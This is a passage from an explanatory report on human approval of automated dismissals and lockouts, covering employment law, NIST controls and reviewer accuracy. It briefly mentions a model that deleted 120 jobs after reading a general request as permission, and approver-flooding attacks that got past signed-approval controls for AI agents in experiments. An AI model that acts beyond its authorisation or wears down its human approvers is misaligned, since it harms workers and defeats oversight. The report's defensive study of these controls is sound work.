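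*Agent Authenticator* also allows mandates, in which a person signs in advance for a range of actions until an expiry date and lists the actions that still need approval each time. That list should include dismissal and access removal. Otherwise a manager could sign a mandate in January to dismiss anyone who falls below 80 percent of the target, and someone who fell below it in June could be dismissed without anyone reviewing the case. The model that deleted 120 jobs similarly treated a general request as permission for a specific action.

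An approval also has to lapse when the facts change. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) describes a framework for controlling AI agents in which the model holds no credentials and only issues proposals. A separate program acts, and it accepts only signed tokens that specify the action, the policy version, an expiry time and a digest of the data behind the proposal. If the data have changed, the token no longer works, and the system must start again, fall back to a safe default (for a dismissal, keeping the worker employed) or escalate.

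Employers have to choose carefully which data the digest covers. An attendance record changes with every shift, so a digest of the whole record would void every approval by the next morning. The digest should cover the dates the case relies on, along with the worker's leave and any adjustments for a disability. The approval then stays valid through an ordinary working day, but becomes void if someone enters a missing period of sick leave.

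These designs are for AI agents in general, which mostly handle payments, files and messages, so applying them to dismissals is an extension. Products on the market may not work this way yet. Pollishetty and Cargill audited ten software environments in which agents run and judged that none produced an approval record that an outsider could verify. A worker who disputes a dismissal, or a court that hears the case, would need such a record.

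### The evidence file

The evidence file should contain at least:

- the source data, such as the individual badge scans with their dates, as well as the total calculated from them
- the reason for the flag, stated as a rule the approver can check ("more than five unexplained absences in 30 days")
- the known error rate for flags of this kind
- counter-evidence, such as a scanner fault on one of the dates or a supervisor's note
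- any protected leave (leave that the employer may not count against the worker) and any adjustments for a disability
- the worker's own account of what happened

The error rate has to come from properly investigated cases. If the employer only counts refusals, an approver who agrees with everything will make the software look perfect. The file should also give the number of cases checked, because a short record without errors is weak evidence of accuracy. A program whose flags are wrong 14 percent of the time would still get 20 in a row right about once in twenty tries (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05).

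A recommending service that searches only for evidence of misconduct will miss other explanations, so a separate query should look for leave, adjustments and technical faults in every case, whatever the score. It must also distinguish between "no leave on record" and "the leave system did not respond". Amazon's leave programs often failed to exchange data, and in such an organisation a blank result is very weak evidence that the employee was not on leave. If a required system doesn't respond, the file stays incomplete and the case cannot reach the approver.

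Protected leave and adjustments also raise a privacy problem. The approver needs to know that an adjustment applies and which recorded lapses it covers, but seldom needs the diagnosis. Someone in HR who already handles medical information can confirm the dates and leave out the medical details.

The reviewer should have the worker's explanation before deciding, because the worker often knows something that isn't in any database. Anyone who has lost access to company email needs another way to reply, such as a phone number or a personal email address. In cases of suspected data theft, telling the worker about the flag may prompt them to copy more files or delete evidence, so the employer could secure the logs first and then ask for an explanation, but still before a final measure takes effect. Silence shouldn't count as an admission, and the file should record how and when someone tried to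 reach the worker.

### Deadlines, deputies and second approvers

The design needs two time limits, one on how long an approver may leave a case unanswered and one on how long a signed approval remains valid. If the approver doesn't answer in time, the case goes to a deputy whom the employer has named in advance, and then perhaps to a more senior manager. If nobody answers, the case lapses without any action. Once an approval expires, the acting service refuses it and the approver has to look at the case again.

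Deputies make unanswered cases rarer, but they don't help every worker. In the earlier example, reviewers left a fifth of cases unanswered. If a deputy answers 80 percent of those and catches errors as well as the reviewers do, only 4 percent go unanswered, and the number of thieves who keep their access by default falls from about four of the 18 to fewer than one. But wrongful lockouts rise from 48 to about 58, because innocent workers also keep their access when a case goes unanswered. Escalation is worth having for serious security cases, but it is a poor reason to pass files to people who know nothing about them.

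A refusal has to be final unless new evidence appears. Otherwise someone can resubmit the same case until an approver agrees. If each approver independently has a 30 percent chance of missing an error, a wrong recommendation that goes to three of them in turn has a 66 percent chance (1 − 0.7³) of getting past at least one. Requiring two approvers to agree lowers the chance of approving the error from 30 percent with one approver to 9 percent (0.3²).

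That 9 percent assumes that the second approver actually reviews the case. Someone who sees a colleague's signature may check less carefully, and if the second approver catches only a fifth of what the first missed, the figure rises to 24 percent. Each approver should therefore answer before seeing the other's answer.

Security standards have long required two people to approve dangerous commands. In SP 800-53, a widely used catalogue of security controls from the US standards institute NIST, control AC-3(2) calls for two authorised people to approve whichever privileged commands and other actions the organisation selects. G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53* reproduces the control. NIST presents it as a defence against insiders and suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. An employer can include dismissals and access removals among the selected actions, although the control does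 not address protecting workers from mistakes.

The case for requiring two approvers is strongest for bulk lists, where one error in a rule can affect hundreds of people, and for powerful accounts, such as those of administrators. Requiring them for every case would be slow and probably unnecessary. Wrongly removing an administrator's access can leave the organisation unable to repair its own systems, and a rival administrator might have reasons to want that access removed. For a bulk list, both approvers should sign for each person separately, because the rule is that an approval covers one person and one version of the evidence.

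Under the older wording, in Tenable's *AC 3(2)*, organisations do not require two approvals when public or environmental safety needs an immediate response. Under the current text, they weigh the risk instead, which seems wiser because a blanket exception encourages people to call things urgent. Almost no dismissals are urgent in that sense. Blocking an account that someone is using to interfere with a chemical plant might be, but a temporary block would be enough there, without a final measure.

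Approvers also need protection from too many requests. Pollishetty and Cargill found that flooding the approver with requests still succeeded 45 to 60 percent of the time in some of their experiments, which used a modelled human approver. Real people may do better or worse, but a signature scheme evidently doesn't solve this problem. The queue should cap the number of cases per approver per day and hold the rest.

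### Who controls the gate

The safeguards fail if one person can change them all. An administrator who can both give the recommending service new permissions and delete the log could dismiss someone and leave no record of how it happened. Under NIST's control on separation of duties, AC-5, as reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, security staff who administer access control should not also administer the audit functions. Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* adds that organisations enforce this separation through account management and access control, so this safeguard also depends on permissions.

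An automated dismissal system therefore needs at least three separate roles: one person sets the thresholds for flags, another approves cases, and a third administers the permissions of the two services. None of them should control the log. Tenable's *800-53|AU-9(5)* describes a further control, AU-9(5), that lets an organisation require authorisation from two people before anyone moves or deletes audit records. Approval records are an obvious use for it, because both the employer and the worker may later depend on them.

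Small firms will struggle to find that many people. They could have an outside provider keep the log, or at least prevent the person who approves dismissals from editing it. Tarleton State University's version of the control, *AC-5*, gives errors as well as abuse as a reason for separating duties. It also requires system owners to keep and regularly review a list of everyone with administrative access. This takes little work even in a firm of thirty people, and might reveal an old login that still allows the recommending service to disable accounts.

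### Carrying out a decision that someone has made

Once an approver has approved a dismissal, the acting service should remove the worker's access automatically, because closing the accounts carries out that decision. A second approval for each account would add work without protecting anyone, and some accounts would stay open because somebody forgot them. The approver does need to specify when access ends, since a worker serving a notice period may still need their email for another month.

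The Diallo case followed much the same chain of orders, but no human decision started it. A missing database field should never trigger a dismissal or an access removal. To enforce this, each downstream system should require the identifier of a signed approval before it acts. The word "terminated" in a record is not enough, because a person, a program or a failed data transfer could have put it there.

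Fixed-term contracts are a harder case. An employer may argue, with some justification, that a person chose the end date when the contract was signed, so closing the accounts on that date carries out a human decision. This argument holds if the date in the system matches the contract and the worker knows the date. The date in Diallo's record did not reflect what anyone had agreed. A sensible system prompts the manager some weeks beforehand to confirm whether the contract will end or continue, and escalates if the manager doesn't reply. If the date still passes without an answer, the worker keeps access for a short extension while someone finds out what was agreed. The employer has to accept that a few accounts will stay open longer than they should.

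Every measure also needs a way to undo it, which the order that disabled Diallo's key card lacked. Before the acting service removes anything, it should save a list of the worker's accounts, permissions and badge rights, so that one command can restore them all. It should disable accounts and delete them only months later. Undoing a measure also means stopping any orders that haven't been carried out yet, telling everyone who received a dismissal notice that it was wrong, and paying the worker for the days lost. A single approver should be able to order all this, even if the original measure needed two.

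Software cannot fully undo a dismissal letter once the worker has read it, so the employer can wait a day after the approval before sending the letter. During that day, the approver can withdraw the approval, and the acting service keeps checking for new evidence.

As a final check, a program with read-only access can search each night for the approval behind every contract that ended and every account that closed. If an approval is missing, someone has bypassed the approval step or an old link between two databases is still active. In either case, the employer should restore the worker's contract or account before investigating.

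### One attendance flag from start to finish

At a hypothetical warehouse, an attendance program flags a worker for six unexplained absences in 30 days, one more than the company allows. The recommending service opens a case and proposes dismissal, but her badge and accounts keep working.

Over the next few days, more evidence is added to the file. The roster shows that she was due to work on all six dates, and the door records contain no scans. The leave system's response shows no approved leave. Of the last 60 attendance flags that someone investigated, 21, or about a third, were based on a wrong record. The worker gets a message that explains the case and gives her five working days to reply. On Wednesday she writes that she was caring for her sick mother on four of the dates, and attaches an email in which the outside firm that administers leave approves her absence.

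The case goes to the site's HR manager on Thursday, with her reply in the file. He is on holiday and forgot to report his absence. The deadline passes the following Monday, and the case moves to his deputy, who runs HR at another site. She notices that the leave system and the email contradict each other. She could refuse at once, but the email might be forged or refer to other dates, so she returns the case and asks for confirmation from the leave firm.

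The firm replies that the leave was genuine and protected. It had filed the record under the worker's pre-transfer staff number, which the warehouse's system did not recognise. The second version of the file therefore shows two unexplained absences, well within the limit. The deputy refuses the dismissal, giving protected leave as the reason, so no approval reaches the acting service. The two remaining absences can count towards a later flag only if the worker has enough new ones.

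If the HR manager had been at his desk and in a hurry, he might have signed the first version on Thursday for a dismissal the following week. The acting service would still have compared the file with the current records before sending the letter. If the firm had corrected the staff number by then, the leave data would no longer have matched the file, and the approval would have been void. If the correction had come a day after the letter, only the undo path would have helped the employee.

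An auditor who had no part in the case reviews it in the monthly check and asks how many other people have leave recorded under an old staff number. There are eleven, and three of them have open attendance cases. All three cases go back to assembly, including one that an approver had signed that morning.

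## What the law asks of the person who approves

The person who approves a dismissal may not know whether it is right, so courts, regulators and legislators have had to work out what to require of the approver. European data protection regulators gave an early answer in their guidelines on Article 22 of the GDPR. The legal scholar Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that the person must have more than a symbolic role and both the power and the competence to change the decision. The guidelines also expect that person to consider all the relevant data.

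They leave out time. A manager who had to clear the hypothetical company's 218 security flags in one eight-hour day would have about two minutes for each. With time added, a genuine approver needs four things:

- authority to refuse, so that a "no" stops the measure and doesn't put the approver's own job at risk
- competence, which means understanding the worker's job, what the score measures and how it tends to go wrong
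- information beyond the score, including the worker's own account
- enough time to read the file and follow up anything odd in it

An approver who lacks one of these can still produce a valid signature, and the software that carries out dismissals cannot detect the problem. Only an outsider who examines how the approver worked can find it, as a Dutch court did with Uber.

### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

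On paper, Uber reviewed suspected fraud carefully. Its ERAF software checked drivers' activity against dozens of fraud rules, according to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the Serbian law firm BDK Advokati. When the software flagged a driver, the case went to two members of Uber's operational risk team. Internal protocols required them to examine other facts and then confirm or rule out fraud. WageIndicator's *March 2021* reports that both had to agree before Uber closed the account.

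*Drivers in Europe net big data rights win against Uber and Ola* (Lomas, 2023) describes four drivers who lost their accounts this way, three in the UK and one in Portugal. Uber told each of them that it had found fraud and that its decision was final. Three of the messages didn't specify what the driver had done. The drivers sued in Amsterdam, and in March 2021 the district court sided with Uber on the question of automation, reasoning that a person was involved because two employees had made the final decision.

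The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the same procedure and, on 4 April 2023, reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers. Uber said that its risk team in Kraków had investigated every case manually, but it did not explain how the reviewers had influenced the outcome. The court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. Uber also had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had, according to the passages quoted in Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023).

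Uber's procedure also included a warning and a temporary block before the final decision, which would have been a natural time to talk to the driver. But WageIndicator's *April 2023* notes that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team had talked to a driver and based its decision on the conversation. The judges concluded that Uber had not shown the review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", so for legal purposes the software alone had closed the three accounts.

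The remaining driver lost on this point. Uber said it had held a personal interview with the driver before the deactivation, which nobody disputed, and the court found that this made real human intervention plausible enough. BDK Advokati and Metikoš both report this loss, although Worker Info Exchange, which brought the case in support of the drivers, describes all four as "robo-fired".

Fountain Court, the chambers of a barrister who advised the drivers' lawyer, correctly presents the ruling as a rejection of Uber's "humans in the loop", but the court rejected only Uber's evidence about its own reviewers. It left open the possibility that reviewers elsewhere make real decisions. A company with conscientious reviewers and poor records could have lost in the same way. The ruling therefore gives employers a practical reason to keep the records Uber couldn't produce, including records of what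 each reviewer knew about the work.

The interview is a questionable test because it shows that somebody spoke to the driver, but not that the conversation could have changed the decision. A platform could respond to the judgment by adding a five-minute call before each deactivation, and a court that checked only whether the call took place would not learn whether it could affect the outcome. Cases in which the driver's explanation led the reviewer to drop the accusation would be much better evidence.

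Under the judgment, a worker who gets a genuine approver also loses the right to an explanation under Article 15 of the GDPR, because the court read that right as applying only to fully automated decisions. The three successful drivers won the right to information about the factors in the decision and roughly how much each had counted. Uber argued that this would expose trade secrets, but the court held that these could not justify withholding everything. The driver who had been to an interview had no such right, even though the same software had raised the suspicion.

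Metikoš objects that an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision a person ultimately makes. He prefers the Austrian regulator's reading, which in 2020 granted a request for an explanation in a case that was not fully automated. He seems to be right that workers need an explanation, because a worker can hardly correct an approver's mistake without knowing what the software told the approver. An employer can solve this problem without waiting for the courts by giving the worker the evidence file.

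In October 2023 a court found that Uber still had not given two of the drivers the required information and owed €584,000 in penalties at €4,000 a day, according to WageIndicator's *October 2023* (2023). That is 146 days of penalties. In the continuing dispute over Uber's deactivations, the Dutch data protection authority has since fined the company nearly €825 million, as CNIL's *Automated decisions* reports.

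### What "meaningful" means in the Netherlands and the UK

The same authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has tried to tell employers in advance what a court would look for. It published a draft for consultation in March 2025 and the final guidance on 23 July. Its *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) draws on European guidelines, scientific literature, court decisions and its staff's experience, and quotes a complaint that precedents are scarce.

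Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* reports that the whitepaper covers every sector and requires human assessors to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use. A warehouse manager who recalculates a productivity score from the original scans and gets the same number has checked only the arithmetic. To meet this standard, the manager would also have to consider relevant factors the score left out, such as a conveyor that stopped for an hour.

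Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on tools for meaningful human intervention* lists four chapters in the draft guidance: human factors, technology and design, process, and governance. Only the first is mainly about the approver. The employer controls the other topics, which seems a sensible division, because a well-trained approver can still fail if the screen hides the counter-evidence or the schedule allows two minutes per case. The guidance is not law, but the Dutch authority that wrote it enforces the GDPR against companies with their European base in the Netherlands, so Uber and others like it have good reason to read it.

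The UK has moved towards allowing more automation but has kept a similar test for whether a person was involved. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the employer reached the decision by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone. The Act doesn't define "meaningful" further, but ministers can specify by regulation what counts, so a future government could raise or lower the standard without a new Act.

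The definition matters less in the UK than in the EU. The old UK rule was largely the same as Article 22, but the new one generally permits significant automated decisions unless they rely on specially protected data, such as health records. The employer must tell the person about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask for it. Data protection law therefore allows a British employer to let software dismiss a worker first and have a person review the case afterwards.

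Unfair dismissal law also gives employees some protection, since employers are expected to investigate and hear the employee before dismissing them. But Uber drivers are "workers" under a 2021 Supreme Court judgment, a status that does not protect them from unfair dismissal. Worker Info Exchange warned in 2023 that an earlier data bill would take away from British drivers the rights they had just won in Amsterdam. That bill lapsed, but its successor made much the same change.

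### California's SB 947

On 30 September 2026 California's governor signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, calls it the first such law in the United States. The act, chapter 859 of the 2026 statutes, takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under the final wording, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), the rules for discipline and dismissal depend on how heavily the employer relied on an automated decision system. Such a system is a program based on machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI that produces a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation, to assist or replace human judgement.

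Under the Act, an employer may not rely solely on such a system. If it relies primarily on the system's output, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision. The Act requires no check if the employer relies on the output less than that.

The ban on sole reliance should rule out most veto windows, because an employer whose manager never answers has relied only on the program. The reviewer must also finish before the worker is told of the dismissal, because the notice to the worker must state that a human has reviewed the decision and corroborated the output. The title of CDF Labor Law's 2026 note for employers, *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger*, describes the law fairly accurately.

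The duty to corroborate is weak, because the original data may be enough to meet it. The reviewer can use "data that was collected or used to produce" the output, or other supporting information such as personnel files, a manager's evaluations, the employee's work, peer reviews or witness interviews, and the word "or" suggests that either will do. In the earlier attendance case, a reviewer who checked the roster and the door records would have confirmed all six absences. The worker's own email saved her, and SB 947 does not require anyone to ask for it.

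"Corroborate" is also a little unfortunate as a verb, because it means looking for support for a decision, while a good reviewer should be at least as interested in reasons why it might be wrong. The Act partly makes up for this by barring the employer from using the output for the decision if the employer can't corroborate it or the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. This gives the reviewer authority over the output, but the employer can still dismiss the worker on other grounds.

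An earlier version of the bill went further, requiring a human reviewer to carry out "an independent investigation" whenever a system's output assisted in a decision, according to a California Legislature analysis. Publicity from the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, changed too. *McNerney Introduces No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026) announced "independent verification" in February, but by the time the bill passed, the office was promising only "verification".

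The earlier version also barred employers from using customer ratings as the only or main input. The final Act drops this ban and lists online customer reviews among the things that can corroborate a decision. So a low customer rating could produce the recommendation, and a few of the negative reviews behind that rating could corroborate it.

### The word "primarily"

Much of the Act depends on whether an employer relied "primarily" on a system, but the Act doesn't define the word. It could mean that the system's score counted for more than everything else combined, or that the worker would have kept the job without the score.

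The reading based on weight and the causal reading can give different answers. Suppose a program flags one warehouse worker out of 2,000, a manager investigates for two days and finds forged timesheets, and the company dismisses the worker. The manager's evidence carried nearly all the weight in the decision, but nobody would have investigated without the flag. The reading based on weight is closer to the ordinary sense of the word. It also fits the structure of the Act, since on the causal reading almost any flag that led to a dismissal would count. Until a court or the Labor Commissioner decides, employers can't be sure which reading applies.

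An employer that investigates properly may then be able to argue that it relied mainly on its own investigation, in which case it owes the worker no notice. It is reasonable to exempt an employer that has done this work, but a careless one can claim the same exemption by adding a paragraph of other reasons to the file.

One clause limits this by shifting the burden of proof in proceedings over sole reliance or missing corroboration. Once someone has shown that the employer used a system to make the decision, the employer has to prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This position is much like Uber's in Amsterdam, where the company needed evidence of what its reviewers had done.

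Someone still has to show that the employer used a system, and the worker may not know that it did. The Act requires a notice only at the time of the dismissal, and only from an employer that accepts that it relied primarily on the software. The notice must say so in plain language, confirm the human review, and give contact details for a person who can explain the decision. It does not have to name the reviewer, who may be someone else. The worker can then ask for a meaningful description of their own data. Earlier drafts in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) entitled the worker to a copy of the most recent 12 months of that data. Employers can provide a description more easily than a copy, but workers will find it harder to check.

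The civil penalty is $500 per violation, less than a week's full-time pay at California's minimum wage. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the Act. They can also seek injunctions, punitive damages and legal costs in court, which may worry a large employer more than the penalty. CalMatters' drafts show that the legislature removed a provision allowing workers themselves to sue for damages. Workers may still be able to sue under a separate California statute, which lets employees seek some labour law penalties on the state's behalf.

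### Who and what SB 947 leaves out

According to Mondaq, an earlier version of the bill covered contractors as well as employees, and deactivation as well as dismissal. The final Act refers to employees, and the legislature deleted "deactivation" everywhere except the clause on the burden of proof, where it remains, probably by oversight. A driver might base an argument on that word, or on the Act's definition of "employ", which includes to "engage" someone to work. Neither argument looks like a dependable substitute for the protection the legislature removed.

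The Act's definition of an automated decision system excludes firewalls, antivirus software, databases and "identity and access management tools". Some such exclusion is necessary, or every failed login might need a human reviewer. But the Act doesn't distinguish between an identity system that rejects a wrong password and one that calculates a risk score and disables a worker's account for a month. An employer could lock a worker out automatically without coming under the Act, at least until the employer disciplined or dismissed them.

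The exclusion may cover more than lockouts. If an employer dismisses a worker because an identity tool marked a login as suspicious, the employer could argue that the tool falls outside the definition. The argument is weaker for a separate monitoring program that scores each employee's behaviour, because it does not control access. But many products combine both functions, and vendors might find it convenient to describe the whole package as access management.

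The Act would probably have done little for Ibrahim Diallo, because he was a contractor and his dismissal apparently involved no statistics, analytics or AI. A law aimed at sophisticated scoring can easily fail to cover a simple program that does more harm.

### The veto and the compromise

SB 947 was a second attempt at SB 7, a similar bill that both houses passed in 2025 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, according to Crowell's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026). In his veto message, Newsom agreed that automated systems could harm workers, but objected that the bill imposed unfocused notice requirements on any business that used even harmless tools, and that some of its restrictions were too broad. He also wanted to see how the state privacy regulator's new rules worked before adding more.

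Business groups had made similar complaints. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that SB 7 would burden employers of every size, including those that used such software for routine matters. The California Hospital Association's *SB 947 (McNerney, D-Stockton)* (2026) lists the new bill among those the association opposed through a coalition. CDF Labor Law warned clients that the obligations would be significant and would add to existing regulations.

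The California Federation of Labor Unions proposed SB 947 (California Legislature, 2026). The unions wanted a law that stopped software from ending a job without a responsible person. In *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection accepted part of each side's case. It credited automated systems with finding patterns in enormous datasets far faster than people can, but warned that relying on them for life-changing decisions can be hazardous.

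SB 947 answers the governor's main objection by not requiring notice before an employer starts to use a system. The legislature also dropped the independent investigation, the limit on customer ratings, the private lawsuit and coverage of gig workers. The Act is still a real improvement on having no rule, because an employer it covers can no longer lawfully let a program dismiss an employee by itself. But most of the concessions removed parts of the bill that would have helped to show whether the human check was any good.

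### California's privacy rules

The California Privacy Protection Agency has a better definition of human involvement. Its rules on automated decision-making, which the state approved in September 2025, require the human to do three things:

1. know how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision
2. review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision
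3. have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis

These requirements correspond closely to competence, information and authority. The second is stricter than SB 947's corroboration requirement, because the reviewer has to consider both the output and other relevant information. Time is not a requirement here either, although a reviewer who spends twenty seconds on a case would struggle to claim that they had analysed it.

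The rules apply to businesses covered by the state's consumer privacy law, broadly larger firms and those that deal heavily in personal data. They cover termination and suspension and extend to independent contractors, whom SB 947 does not cover. Businesses already using the technology for such decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

Under the definition, technology does not replace human decision-making if a human is genuinely involved, so the business does not have to give notice or explain the technology's logic. SB 947's duties to corroborate and notify apply even when a human makes the final decision. An employer subject to both laws can therefore avoid the duties under the privacy rules by appointing a genuine approver, but still owes the employee a notice under SB 947. For a contractor, the same appointment may remove the only right to an explanation that either law provides,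 which is the difficulty Metikoš found in the Amsterdam judgment.

### Platform workers in the EU

The EU's Platform Work Directive covers the people whom California dropped. Under Article 10, a human must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's contract or account. The rule applies to the self-employed as well as employees, and makes no exception for accounts closed for security reasons. It comes closer to a legal requirement for an approval gate than anything in the GDPR.

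Article 10 also requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee their automated systems. Those staff must have the competence, training and authority to override decisions, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. Without this protection, a reviewer who expects to lose their job after too many refusals is unlikely to use that authority. The protection covers the people who oversee and evaluate the systems. The article does not clearly extend it to every employee who signs a deactivation, and requires only that the signatory be human.

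Uber's two reviewers in Kraków were also human, so courts will have to decide whether a symbolic review satisfies Article 10. They will probably look to the GDPR cases. If they read Article 10 literally, a platform could comply by paying someone to approve decisions without reviewing them.

Article 11 lets a worker ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported, and discuss it with a contact person who has the competence and authority to deal with it. A platform that restricts, suspends or closes an account must give written reasons no later than the day the measure takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply in writing. Because these rights also cover decisions that software only supported, a platform can't avoid them by having a human make the final decision, and on this point the directive fills the gap that the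 Amsterdam court left.

Member states have until 2 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law. A directive does not by itself give a driver a claim against a private company, so drivers in a country that misses the deadline will have to rely mainly on the GDPR until that country passes its law.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act will eventually protect employees outside platforms. It classes AI as high-risk when it is used to decide on dismissals or to monitor and evaluate workers. Under Article 14, the provider must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to follow a machine's advice without enough checking), interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse that output. Article 26 requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.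 The employer must also tell workers and their representatives before using the system.

These duties require a capable overseer, but they don't require anyone to approve a dismissal before it takes effect. A person who can reverse a dismissal the next day arguably has everything Article 14 requires. The law is stricter about most systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, where no one may act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it.

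Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in decisions that seriously affect them, even when those decisions are not fully automated. The oversight duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them for employment systems until 2 December 2027.

### A handwritten signature in Germany

Germany has required something close to a named approver since 2000, for reasons unconnected with AI. Under section 623 of its Civil Code, notice ending an employment relationship is valid only if it is in writing and signed by hand, so an email, a scan or an electronic signature does not count. If somebody signs on the employer's behalf without attaching proof of authority, the employee can in many cases make the notice ineffective by promptly rejecting it.

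Under the German rule, software can draft and print the dismissal letter, but the dismissal has no effect until a person signs it by hand. This makes the rule a robust approval gate, and a German employer could not have dismissed an employee through a chain of automatic orders. However, the rule doesn't cover access removal or freelance contracts, and a fixed-term contract can expire without notice. The signature also shows only who approved the dismissal, not what they read before signing.

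Where there is a works council, the employer must also inform it of the reasons and hear its views before every dismissal. A dismissal without this step is void. The council normally has a week to respond, or three days if the employer wants to dismiss without notice. It can rarely block the dismissal, but it may know about a broken scanner or a sick mother, and the employer must wait long enough to hear about it.

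Set side by side, the rules are most explicit about authority and competence:

| Rule | Authority to refuse | Competence | Information beyond the score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines on Article 22 | Required | Required | All relevant data | Not mentioned |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Only "meaningful" involvement | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| SB 947 | A finding of error bars use of the output | Not mentioned | Optional | Not mentioned |
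| California privacy rules | Required | Required | Required | Not mentioned |
| Platform Work Directive, for oversight staff | Required, with job protection | Required | Not specified | Indirectly, through enough staff |
| AI Act | Required | Required | Enough to interpret the output | Indirectly, through "support" |
| German signature rule | Signatory must be able to act for the employer | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

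### A chief executive and 150 names

In August 2021 Aleksandr Agapitov, the founder and chief executive of the video game payments company Xsolla, dismissed about 150 people, many of them in the Russian city of Perm. He explained in an email to them that his data team had analysed their activity in Jira, Confluence, Gmail, chats, documents and dashboards, and had tagged them as "unengaged and unproductive".

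The dismissals involved a human decision, since Agapitov put his name to them and defended them in public. He had full authority to strike any name off the list or reject the whole list. He presumably also knew the business well, but the email doesn't show whether he knew how the team had weighted the different kinds of activity or how often its tags were wrong.

The case looks weakest on information. The email cites only software activity, which would be low for someone who spent the day on the phone to clients or thinking about a hard engineering problem. It doesn't mention anyone talking to the people on the list or checking with their team leaders. Such checks may have happened anyway, but a company defending the dismissals would need to show them. Uber lost in Amsterdam because it lacked that kind of evidence, even though it had two reviewers for each driver.

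SB 947's ban on sole reliance would not have stopped Agapitov if he could show that he had exercised some judgement of his own. He would have found it much harder to deny that he relied primarily on the tags. In that case, Xsolla would have needed a human to corroborate each dismissal, and if it had skipped this for all 150, the civil penalties would have come to $75,000 at one violation per person. The German rule would have required Agapitov to sign 150 letters, which he could have done in under an hour without learning anything about the people named in them.

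No public record shows how long he spent on the list. At half an hour per person, a proper review would have taken 75 hours, nearly two working weeks for one chief executive. Team leaders who knew the people could have shared the work and finished it in a few days, if he had let them take names off the list.

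## Whether reviewers catch wrong recommendations

Even an approver with authority, competence, a full evidence file and enough time will get some cases wrong. The number of errors depends on how well the approver can tell a correct flag from a false alarm, and on how sure the approver wants to be before approving. Signal-detection theory treats these as separate quantities. An employer can improve the approver's ability to tell them apart with better evidence and training, and can change how sure the approver wants to be with instructions and incentives.

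### Skill and threshold

The detector in the hypothetical company flagged 18 thieves and about 200 innocent people. A reviewer who approves 95 percent of the correct flags and 20 percent of the false alarms dismisses 17 thieves and 40 innocent people. That spares 160 innocent people whom the software alone would have dismissed, but most of the people dismissed are still innocent. A reviewer who approves 95 percent of all flags dismisses 17 thieves and 190 innocent people, almost the same result as having no reviewer.

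If *h* is the share of right flags the reviewer approves and *f* the share of false alarms, the usual measure of skill is

d′ = z(*h*) − z(*f*)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0, 95 percent becomes about 1.64 and 20 percent becomes about −0.84. The careful reviewer has a d′ of about 2.5. The reviewer who approves 95 percent of everything has a d′ of zero, because those approvals don't depend on whether the flag is right.

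A reviewer can become stricter without becoming any more skilled. The first three rows of this table all have a d′ of about 2.5:

| Reviewer | Right flags approved | False alarms approved | Thieves dismissed | Innocent people dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient threshold | 95% | 20% | 17 | 40 |
| Stricter | 80% | 5% | 14 | 10 |
| Very strict | 56% | 1% | 10 | 2 |
| No skill | 95% | 95% | 17 | 190 |

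With the very strict threshold, five in six dismissals are justified, but eight of the flagged thieves keep their jobs. The right threshold depends on how bad each mistake is. If the employer thinks dismissing an innocent worker is ten times as bad as keeping a thief, the approver should require odds of guilt of at least 10 to 1. A flag alone gives odds of only 18 to 200, or about 1 to 11, so the rest of the file has to contain evidence about 110 times as likely to turn up if the worker is guilty as if the worker is innocent. A copy of the customer database on the worker's private drive might meet that standard, but a login at three in the morning would not.

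Only experiments can measure *h* and *f* for real reviewers, and there appear to be none on dismissals. Cheon and Erickson's warehouse interviews come closest to workplace discipline, but they can't show how often managers decide correctly. The best numbers come from security work, followed by hiring and lending.

### Security analysts and planted mistakes

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft product that sorts suspicious emails. Bono works for Microsoft, which has an interest in the result, but the trial is unusually useful because he planted mistakes in it.

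In the experiment, 167 professional security analysts from outside Microsoft each reviewed 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported, and classified each email as malicious or not. One group of 52 worked without AI. A second group of 56 saw the AI's verdict and a short explanation. The remaining 59 received the emails in the AI's order, with the ones it judged malicious first, but didn't know an AI was involved.

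The AI had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono created some by reversing its verdict and substituting a plausible explanation, for instance one from a genuine Microsoft 365 email for a fake one. Each analyst's queue contained one harmless email that the AI called malicious and one malicious email that it called harmless. These are the results for the analysts who saw the verdicts and those who worked without AI:

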